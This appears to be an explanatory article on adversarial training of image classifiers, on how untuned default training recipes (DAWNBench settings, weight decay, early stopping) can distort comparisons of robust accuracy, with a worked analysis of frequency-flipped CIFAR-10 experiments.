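# Comparing the robustness of adversarially trained networks when hyperparameters were not tuned

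## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and default training settings

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs well will often mislabel them after someone changes their pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Adversarial training counters such attacks by applying them to the training images during training and fitting the network to the altered versions.

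Every training run also needs hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts. Together with the schedule and data augmentation, they make up a training recipe. Because adversarial training is slow, many researchers copy a default recipe instead of searching for good settings. They take it from an earlier paper or a submission to a benchmark such as DAWNBench, which ranked entries by training speed. A network trained this way may score lower than it would have with tuned settings. If this shortfall differs between two networks, a comparison of their scores partly measures how well the copied recipe suited each one.

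### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each input first and then minimise the loss that results:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, D the distribution of the data and δ the perturbation. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. The perturbation radius ε limits the size of δ. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still starts from this formula in its work on adversarial training that needs less computation.

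A radius is meaningful only with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a perturbation. Under the l-infinity norm, ε caps the change to any pixel value. Under the l2 norm, it caps the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses the customary radii. CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, has a radius of 8/255 in l-infinity (about 3% of the full brightness range) and 0.5 in l2. ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, has an l-infinity radius of 4/255.

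On CIFAR-10, some perturbations allowed by the l-infinity limit of 8/255 break the l2 limit of 0.5, and vice versa. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 satisfies the l2 limit but is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit. A robustness score therefore means little without its norm and radius.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 and a radius of 8, one update of the weights went like this:

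1. Draw a batch of training images and add to each a random perturbation of at most 8 per pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original image back to the limit.
5. Go back to the gradient computation until there have been seven moves.
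6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and take an ordinary training step.

In symbols, each move is $x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$, where α = 2 is the step size and Π is the clipping. Danskin's theorem supports the last step in the list, since it implies that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common network components are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

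The main alternative is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced. Its loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another for stability:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol f stands for the network's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The clean term is needed because the KL term doesn't use the correct label, so a useless network that gave every image the same answer would make the KL term zero. A larger weight λ makes the network's predictions more stable but usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ. The notation above follows *Do Wider Neural Networks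 Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), where the usual TRADES setting is λ = 6.

### Robust accuracy and the attacks that estimate it

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged.

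Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. One successful perturbation shows that the network is not robust on an image, but when an attack fails, a stronger one might still find an adversarial example inside the radius. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) starts from this problem. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Certified methods prove for some images that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. The share of images with such a proof, the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust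 accuracy, often a very loose one.

Loose upper bounds on robust accuracy have made defences look stronger than they were. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising the usual cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts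 as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all cases but one, and the drop was larger than 10 points in 13 cases. Rankings also changed. A 2019 defence by Zhang and Wang had a reported robust accuracy of 60.6%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but under AutoAttack the figures were 36.64% and 44.04%. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is much tighter, and testers can't choose the wrong attack settings because there are none to choose.

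### What a training recipe fixes

Besides the choice of attack for scoring, there are a dozen choices in the recipe used to train the network. The table lists the main ones. The examples are the CIFAR-10 defaults from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), except for the augmentation, which comes from Mądry and colleagues.

| Setting | What it does | Example |
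|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scales the size of each weight update | 0.1 |
| Schedule | Lowers the learning rate as training proceeds, so that the weights settle | Divide by 10 at epochs 100 and 105 |
| Epochs | Sets the number of passes over the training images | 110 |
| Batch size | Sets how many images contribute to one update; small batches give noisier updates | 128 |
| Weight decay | Pulls the weights towards zero and so discourages overfitting | 0.0005 |
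| Data augmentation | Varies the training images at random | Crops and flips |
| Training radius | Limits the perturbations during training | 8/255 |
| Attack steps | Set how hard the training attack searches within the radius | 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Stopping rule | Decides which stage of the training run becomes the final network | Best accuracy under 10-step PGD |

TRADES adds another hyperparameter, λ. The number of attack steps matters more than it may seem. Training with a single step takes little compute, but Teymourian and colleagues describe a common failure in which accuracy under multi-step PGD falls to nearly 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply.

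Pang and colleagues collected the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found little agreement. Epochs ran from 30 to 300, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3. Some of these differences hardly matter. When the authors raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, the AutoAttack score of a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, moved by less than half a point. Replacing the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, by Adam took the same network from 48.51% to 44.04%. (The Adam result is for a learning rate of 0.0001, and a search over learning rates might have closed part of that gap, so even this figure suffers from the problem it illustrates.)

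Reusing settings from earlier work can be a deliberate choice. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a fast training method defeats its own purpose if it needs time-consuming tuning for each dataset. They keep their method's settings fixed throughout and run each rival method in the single best configuration from earlier work. This is a sensible way to find out how well the methods perform for a user who doesn't tune them, but it doesn't show how well each could perform with tuning.

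### The tuning shortfall

A weak attack makes a reported score too high for the network as it was trained. An unsuitable recipe makes the score too low for the network as it could have been trained. The second error needs a name and a definition. For a network A, the tuning shortfall is

$$S(A)=\mathrm{best}(A)-\mathrm{default}(A)$$

where default(A) is the score under the default recipe and best(A) is the highest score in a stated search over recipes. If the search includes the default recipe, S(A) cannot be negative. The idea has a precedent outside robustness research. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, defined the tunability of a learning algorithm on a dataset as its expected loss at a reference setting minus its expected loss at the best setting, and estimated it for six algorithms on 38 datasets.

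Now suppose that a paper compares A with B and gives both the default recipe. Since default(A) = best(A) − S(A), and likewise for B,

$$\mathrm{default}(A)-\mathrm{default}(B)=\big[\mathrm{best}(A)-\mathrm{best}(B)\big]-\big[S(A)-S(B)\big]$$

The reported difference equals the difference at the best settings minus the difference between the shortfalls. Some invented robust accuracies, in per cent, make the consequence plain:

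| | best(A) | best(B) | S(A) | S(B) | default(A) | default(B) | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shortfalls | 54 | 51 | 4 | 4 | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Unequal shortfalls | 54 | 51 | 6 | 1 | 48 | 50 | −2 |

When the shortfalls are equal, both scores are 4 points too low and the comparison is still right. The weaker network, B, comes out ahead in the unequal case, as it does whenever A's shortfall, S(A), exceeds B's, S(B), by more than A's true lead, which is 3 points here. Training both networks with the same recipe doesn't prevent this, because the recipe can suit one much better than the other.

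Pang and colleagues' experiments on batch size show a reversal of this kind. They trained ResNet-18 and the much wider WRN-34-10 at four batch sizes, first with the learning rate held at 0.1 and then with the rate scaled in proportion to the batch size. At batch size 512 and learning rate 0.1, ResNet-18 scored 50.69% under 10-step PGD and WRN-34-10 scored 50.17%. Their best results in the same set of runs were 53.58% and 56.60%, which are 2.89 and 6.43 points higher. The wider network therefore led by about 3 points at its best but trailed by half a point at this setting. The deficit is small, and Pang and colleagues did not propose 512 as a default, but anyone who had adopted it for both networks would have concluded that the extra width gave no benefit.

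The shortfall S(A) depends on the search space and the choice of accuracy measure as well as the network. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 at ten values of λ and measured its robust accuracy with 20-step PGD. If λ = 1 is the default, robust accuracy is 44.68%. A search from 0.1 to 1 finds nothing better, so the shortfall is zero. Extending the search to 5 raises the best score to 50.64%, a shortfall of 5.96 points. For a small network on MNIST, the same extension gains only 0.90 points. Zhang and colleagues call their method "not very sensitive" to λ, which understates its sensitivity on CIFAR-10. If the score is clean accuracy instead, the best value is at the other end of the range, at λ = 0.1, so the best recipe depends on which accuracy is used.

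The effect of one setting can also depend on the others. At batch size 512, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 improved the WRN-34-10 by more than 5 points, but at another batch size the same change might make it worse. Probst and colleagues measure the tunability of a single hyperparameter with all the others at their defaults. *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) instead defines tuning risk, the loss from leaving one hyperparameter at its default while tuning the rest. When settings interact, the two measures can give different results for the same hyperparameter.

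Adding runs to a hyperparameter search never lowers the best score found, so a shortfall measured with ten runs may understate the one a hundred runs would find. Robustness researchers can rarely do that many. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

The shortfall from a default setting also depends on the attack used for scoring. Pang and colleagues tested a recipe that cuts some of the training attacks short, which raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 82.52% to 86.56%. If this recipe were the default, the shortfall in robust accuracy under 10-step PGD would be 0.36 points (53.22% against 53.58% for the ordinary recipe), which most people would accept for the gain in clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the shortfall would be 2.47 points (46.04% against 48.51%).

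The best value of a setting can even be high for one attack and low for another. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied attackers who cannot inspect the target network. Some build adversarial examples on a substitute network and transfer them to the target, while others build them using the target's answers to queries. Lowering the learning rate in training improved robustness to transferred examples by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. A search that scored networks on only one of these attacks could choose a learning rate that leaves them weaker against the other.

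## Frequency-flipped images trained with DAWNBench settings

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) studied which image patterns neural networks use to tell classes apart. In one experiment, they swapped the coarse and fine detail in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, trained networks adversarially on the altered images and measured robust accuracy. They took their hyperparameters from DAWNBench submissions, and these "were not optimized in any form during this work". They warned that a network might reach higher accuracy or robustness than their tables show, especially on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the alteration lowered the networks' robust accuracy by 13 to 15 points, although in principle it makes the images no harder to defend.

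### What DAWNBench rewarded

Coleman, Kang and colleagues ran the DAWNBench competition from November 2017 to April 2018 and describe it in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018). Teams that trained image classifiers on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 competed on the time and the dollar cost, using rented cloud hardware, of reaching a set accuracy on held-out images. For ImageNet the target was 93% top-5 accuracy, meaning the correct label was among the network's five best guesses for 93% of the images. Entrants such as Google and Intel brought the training time below 30 minutes during the competition, and later submissions brought it below 3 minutes. The competition did not reward accuracy beyond the target or robustness to attacks.

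Settings chosen for speed can leave little margin for reaching the target accuracy. When Coleman and colleagues reran the leading ImageNet entries, one ResNet-50 entry reached the target in only three of five runs. On 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, the fast-trained networks did about as well as a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. But these were clean photographs, so the result doesn't extend to robust accuracy.

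Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, brought two techniques from the leading entries into adversarial training. Mixed-precision arithmetic does many of the calculations with 16-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. A cyclic learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to a maximum over the first half of training and falls back to zero over the second half. With N epochs and a maximum of η_max, the rate after t epochs is

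$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\Big(1-\Big|\frac{2t}{N}-1\Big|\Big)$$

With both techniques, seven-step PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 10 epochs and 17 minutes. Mądry and colleagues' code, which trains a different network, needed 205 epochs and almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Wong and colleagues in effect kept DAWNBench's goal of reaching an accuracy threshold in the shortest time, but used robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy.

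They also tuned the maximum learning rate for each training method, setting it as high as it would go without making the training loss diverge. This finds a rate that trains quickly, but not necessarily the one that gives the best final robust accuracy. The borrowed techniques also suited some methods better than others. "Free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights, gained less from the cyclic schedule than PGD training did. On ImageNet, combining it with the full set of fast techniques made its results worse.

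Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, later used the schedule for one-step adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that it did significantly worse as the batch size grew. They attributed this to the smaller number of weight updates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 15 epochs give about 5,900 updates at a batch size of 128 but only about 370 at 2,048, and the learning rate has to rise and fall within those updates. For their own large-batch method, they went back to a schedule that lowers the rate in sudden drops.

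Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoided this problem by using a batch size of 128. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 50 epochs with the cyclic schedule, a maximum learning rate of 0.21 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They used the same values for three quite different architectures and for both the original and the altered images, and their settings for adversarial training were similar to those for standard training. Wong and colleagues had at least adjusted the maximum learning rate for each method, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not.

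### Flipping the frequencies of an image

The alteration uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. One colour channel x of a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 1,024 patterns. The weight of pattern (k, l) is

$$X_{k,l}=c_k\,c_l\sum_{m=0}^{31}\sum_{n=0}^{31}x_{m,n}\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)k}{64}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)l}{64}$$

where c₀ = √(1/32) and every other c is √(2/32). The numbers k and l set how fast the pattern varies down and across the image. Pattern (0, 0) is flat, and its weight records the average brightness. Pattern (31, 31) is the finest of all and changes sign from each pixel to the next.

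To flip an image, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did the following:

1. Compute the DCT weights of each colour channel.
2. Reverse the order of the rows and of the columns in the table of weights, so that the weight at (k, l) moves to (31 − k, 31 − l).
3. Turn the rearranged weights back into pixels.

Flipping an image's frequencies swaps broad areas of light and shade with fine texture. No information is lost, since a second flip restores the original image. But a network trained only on ordinary images cannot classify flipped ones reliably. After standard training on CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, correctly classified 93.03% of ordinary test images but only 10.3% of flipped ones, about chance for ten classes.

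### Robust accuracy before and after the flip

A network trained on flipped images from the start does much better. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained and tested some networks on original images and others on flipped images, and the table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent. VGG-19 is an older convolutional design with 19 layers, and LeNet is a small network for handwritten digits.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
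|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.39 → 87.42 | 73.76 → 71.39 | 50.15 → 35.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.05 → 88.67 | 82.20 → 73.64 | 52.38 → 37.24 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03 → 91.19 | 82.90 → 78.32 | 54.86 → 42.32 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.35 → 99.34 | 98.32 → 98.29 | 76.01 → 74.68 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.53 → 99.52 | 98.89 → 98.75 | 80.26 → 81.97 |

The l2 perturbation radius was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for MNIST. The CIFAR-10 radius is twice RobustBench's, so these scores are not comparable with those on its leaderboard.

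On CIFAR-10, the frequency flip lowered robust accuracy by 14.51 points for VGG-19, 15.14 for ResNet-18 and 12.54 for DenseNet-121. With standard training, the same three architectures lost less than 2 points of clean accuracy, so they can learn to classify flipped images almost as well as ordinary ones. On MNIST, the flip had little effect even on robust accuracy, which fell 1.33 points for LeNet and rose 1.71 for ResNet-18.

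Lower clean accuracy accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained VGG-19 lost just 2.37 points of clean accuracy. Of the original test images that it classified correctly, 68% stayed correct under attack, compared with 50% of the flipped ones.

The flip also roughly doubled DenseNet-121's lead over ResNet-18 in robust accuracy, from 2.48 points on the original images to 5.08 points on the flipped ones. The order of the three networks stayed the same.

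### Why the best possible classifier loses nothing

Flipped CIFAR-10 images are no harder to defend than ordinary ones, because the flip is reversible. This argument is not in the paper, which uses reversibility only to define the attack.

Write an image as a vector, D for the DCT and P for the reordering of the weights. The flip is then the matrix

$$T=D^{\top}PD$$

With the constants given above, D is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. P only moves entries around, so it preserves length too. Hence T is orthogonal, and for any two images x and x′

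$$\|Tx-Tx'\|_2=\|x-x'\|_2$$

The flip acts like a rotation or reflection of the whole space of images, so the distance between any two images stays the same.

Now take any classifier f for ordinary images and build a classifier g for flipped images that undoes the flip and then applies f, so that g(z) = f(Tz). Since flipping twice changes nothing,

$$g(Tx+\delta)=f(x+T\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|T\delta\|_2=\|\delta\|_2$$

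Any perturbation that fools g on a flipped image therefore corresponds to one of equal length that fools f on the original image, and vice versa. The two classifiers have the same clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy at every l2 radius. Any classifier for flipped images can likewise be converted into one for ordinary images, so the best possible classifiers for the two versions of the dataset are equally robust.

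The classifier g is easy to build because it is an ordinary network with one fixed linear layer in front. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that had a measured robust accuracy of 52.38% on original images. With this layer added, it would score the same on flipped images without retraining. The ResNet-18 that they trained on flipped images scored 37.24%, so that combination of network and training recipe fell about 15 points short of an achievable robust accuracy.

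The argument depends on the l2 norm. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 stays within the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, but the flip turns this change into a fine pattern whose largest values are almost 16/255. Under an l-infinity limit, the flipped dataset would be a different problem.

### Pixel range, augmentation and the strength of the attack

Real attacks on images must also keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and the flip does not preserve this range. A grey image with every value at 0.5 becomes a pattern that oscillates between about −1 and 1. If Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had clipped the flipped images to that range, the attacker would have had different sets of allowed perturbations for the original and flipped images, and the argument would have failed.

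They avoided this by flipping the limits along with the images. With C as the set of perturbations allowed on the original image, the set allowed on the flipped image is

$$\hat{C}=\{\hat\delta : T\hat\delta\in C\}$$

The attacker may use a perturbation if it satisfies the length and pixel limits after the flip is undone. The correspondence between f and g then holds with the pixel limits included.

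One small numerical difference remains between the attacks on ordinary and flipped images. On ordinary images, PGD can return a perturbation to the allowed set by shortening it and clipping the pixels. On flipped images, the length limit applies to one representation and the pixel limits to the other, so the experiments used Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between the two limits and approaches a point that satisfies both. The algorithm was stopped after five rounds, when the remaining error was reportedly small. This error could make the attack slightly too strong or too weak, but it is unlikely to explain a 15-point loss, especially since there is no such loss on MNIST under the same procedure.

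Data augmentation could break the correspondence during training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list no augmentation among their settings, but if they used any, its effect would depend on whether it came before or after the frequency flip. Mirroring an image left to right is harmless for most photographs. But mirroring a flipped 32 × 32 image gives the same result as mirroring the photograph, reversing the sign of every pixel value and then flipping it. A network trained this way would in effect have to learn photographs and their negatives together. This would not change what the best possible classifier can do, but the training recipe would work less well on flipped images.

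The argument concerns true robust accuracy, but the scores in the table are upper bounds from an attack. The paper lists PGD with seven steps and gives no AutoAttack results. If seven-step PGD comes closer to the worst case on the flipped networks than on the original ones, the true loss is smaller than the measured 13 to 15 points; if the reverse is true, it is larger.

### How much of the loss comes from the recipe

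Setting measurement error aside, the network and the recipe must share the loss between them. The tuning shortfall makes the division precise. For a network A, write o for original images and f for flipped images, and let "best" mean the highest score of that architecture in a search over recipes, without the extra layer that undoes the flip. Then

$$\mathrm{default}_o(A)-\mathrm{default}_f(A)=\big[\mathrm{best}_o(A)-\mathrm{best}_f(A)\big]+\big[S_f(A)-S_o(A)\big]$$

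The first bracket is the network's share, the loss that would remain after tuning on both versions. The second is the recipe's share, which is positive if the default settings suit flipped images less well than ordinary ones. For ResNet-18, the two add up to 15.14 points. If, for example, a search raised its score from 52.38% to 54% on original images and from 37.24% to 45% on flipped ones, the network's share would be 9 points and the recipe's share 6.14. With other search results, the recipe's share could be nearly all of the loss or none of it. Nobody can determine the split from the published scores, because each network was trained with only one recipe.

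The network architecture probably accounts for some of the difference. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's two lead authors, repeats that the hyperparameters were not tuned and adds that the work did not investigate architecture. Modas also cites later research that found architectures have strong built-in preferences for certain directions in the space of images, usually low-frequency ones. The flip moves the main content of a photograph out of those directions. But this explanation is limited, because the same architectures lost little accuracy on flipped images in standard training. If they have a built-in handicap, it shows up mainly in adversarial training.

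The training settings may also contribute to the shortfall. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is sensitive to weight decay, which was the same in all of these runs, and searches on other datasets have found better settings than the defaults. The learning rate and schedule came from a competition on ordinary images, where people had refined them for clean accuracy over many submissions. Nobody had tuned them for flipped images, so a larger shortfall on those images would not be surprising.

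A recipe search on both versions would separate the two shares. Training a ResNet-18 on flipped images with the fixed layer in front would also help. Its result should closely match the original 52.38%, and if it didn't, the attack or the augmentation would be at fault.

### Why a claim about margins needs less tuning

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used flipped images to study margins, not to show that such images are hard to defend. An image's margin in a set of directions is the length of the smallest perturbation, restricted to those directions, that changes the network's answer. They measured margins separately for blocks of DCT patterns, from low to high frequency. Networks with standard training on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. In networks trained on flipped images, this order was roughly reversed. They concluded that a network's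 decision boundaries lie close to the images only in directions where the training data carry information about the class.

This claim compares margins at different frequencies within one network from a single training run. If a poor recipe makes every margin a third smaller, robust accuracy falls but the order of the margins stays the same. The CIFAR-10 results support this. With standard training, the margins were so even across frequencies that the reversal was hard to see, but it was clear in the adversarially trained networks, including those that had lost 13 to 15 points of robust accuracy.

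Using the same training settings for every version of the images supports attributing the reversal to the data, because only the data changes. Tuning the settings separately for each version would have let a critic attribute the reversal to the new settings instead. But a claim about how robust a network can be on flipped images requires a separate hyperparameter search for each version.

Some of the other effects in the paper are also far larger than any likely gain from tuning. One experiment removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images by keeping only the 16 × 16 block of lowest-frequency weights. On these filtered images, the clean accuracy of a DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary images fell from 93.03% to 27.45%. The same architecture trained on the filtered images classified 89.67% of ordinary test images correctly. A better learning rate might change these figures by a few points,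 but it is very unlikely to change the conclusion that the first network relied on high frequencies and the second did not.

Tuning could still affect the details. Training settings that shrank high-frequency margins much more than low-frequency ones would change the shape of the pattern, and the reversal was not an exact mirror image. It is uncertain how much the settings contributed to that mismatch or to the lost robustness.

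Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, also relied on default settings for a purpose other than measuring robustness. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially with default hyperparameters and used it to generate and repair images, by changing pixels so as to raise the network's score for a chosen class. They kept the setup generic on purpose, to show what the basic method could do without further optimisation. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. Even so, its images had an Inception Score, a quality measure based on another classifier's predictions, of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. (On a second measure, Fréchet Inception Distance, BigGAN was far ahead.)

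The lack of tuning doesn't weaken the claim that a robust classifier can generate recognisable images, since the default settings were enough. It matters more for comparisons where the method did worse. On CIFAR-10, its Inception Score was 7.5, compared with 9.22 for BigGAN, and better training settings might have closed some of that gap.

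## Weight decay and early stopping on CIFAR-10

In 2020, several groups found that ordinary training settings could change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by as much as the gains reported for new training methods. Training length and weight decay mattered most. Both affect robust accuracy far more than clean accuracy, so a bad choice is easy to miss.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training. They ran 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% under 10-step PGD shortly after the first drop in learning rate, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and clean accuracy on the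 test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. Training for as long as possible is a reasonable default in ordinary training, where test accuracy usually keeps improving, but in this adversarial training run it lowered robust test accuracy by 8.2 points from its peak.

They found similar declines on other datasets. Robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it fell by 22.8 points when they continued training a published network, although accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch at the end. The size of the decline also depends on the perturbation radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares l-infinity radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and reports much milder overfitting at 2/255.

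Robust overfitting appears only on images that the network has not trained on, whereas a multi-step attack on the training images reveals the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training.

Comparing a method that stops early with one that trains to the end favours the first. TRADES had this advantage because its code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops after epoch 76, close to peak robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 to the end with each method and also recorded the best checkpoint, meaning the saved copy with the highest robust accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under the same PGD attack.

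| Method | Best checkpoint | Average of last five epochs | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| TRADES | 55.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 |

TRADES leads PGD training by 6.4 points if TRADES stops at its peak and PGD training runs to the end, but PGD training leads by 1.8 points if both stop at their peaks. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of "virtually all" recent improvements on PGD training. For TRADES, this conclusion did not hold in tests with equal weight decay and stronger attacks.

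They also tested other remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, including two kinds of data augmentation and penalties on large weights. None of these alone beat early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%, but they still had to pick a good checkpoint because the accuracy fluctuated so much.

The learning rate still needed tuning with early stopping. The smoother schedules all reached a lower peak robust accuracy than the one with sudden drops. Using a rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the first drop raised that schedule's peak from 53.3% to 54.0%, so tuning could improve on the default by at least 0.7 points.

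A short cyclic schedule can avoid robust overfitting if its length is right. Rice and colleagues found that one-step adversarial training for 50 epochs, with a maximum learning rate of 0.2, ended close to the best accuracy of a 200-epoch run. Fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and more caused overfitting again. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used almost the same schedule, so their networks may have largely avoided robust overfitting on ordinary images. But these networks were trained against a multi-step attack, and nobody has checked whether 50 epochs is also the right length for frequency-flipped images.

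### Three common values of weight decay

Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two of the 21 stopped training early. Pang and colleagues think 0.0002 became common because Mądry and colleagues had used it.

Weight decay w adds a multiple of the weights to the gradient at each update:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(\nabla_\theta L+w\,\theta)$$

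where η is the learning rate. The usual optimizer also has momentum, which carries most of each update over into the next and, at the customary value of 0.9, makes the pull towards zero about ten times as strong. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, weights that received no other gradient would shrink by about 4% per epoch at w = 0.0001 and about 18% at w = 0.0005. The values look close, but their effects are not.

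Pang and colleagues started from Rice and colleagues' settings, shortened training to 110 epochs and then varied the settings, mostly one at a time. The table gives their results, in per cent, for PGD training of a WRN-34-10 with an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
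| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Clean accuracy varies by 0.27 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.76. (Pang and colleagues' headline figure of more than 7 points is for 10-step PGD.) A search guided by clean accuracy would pick a weight decay of 0.0002 and lose 3.47 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A clean accuracy near 86% therefore does not show that an adversarially trained network is well tuned. The pattern was similar for WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide. At 0.0002 it scored 49.03% under AutoAttack, below the narrower network at 0.0005.

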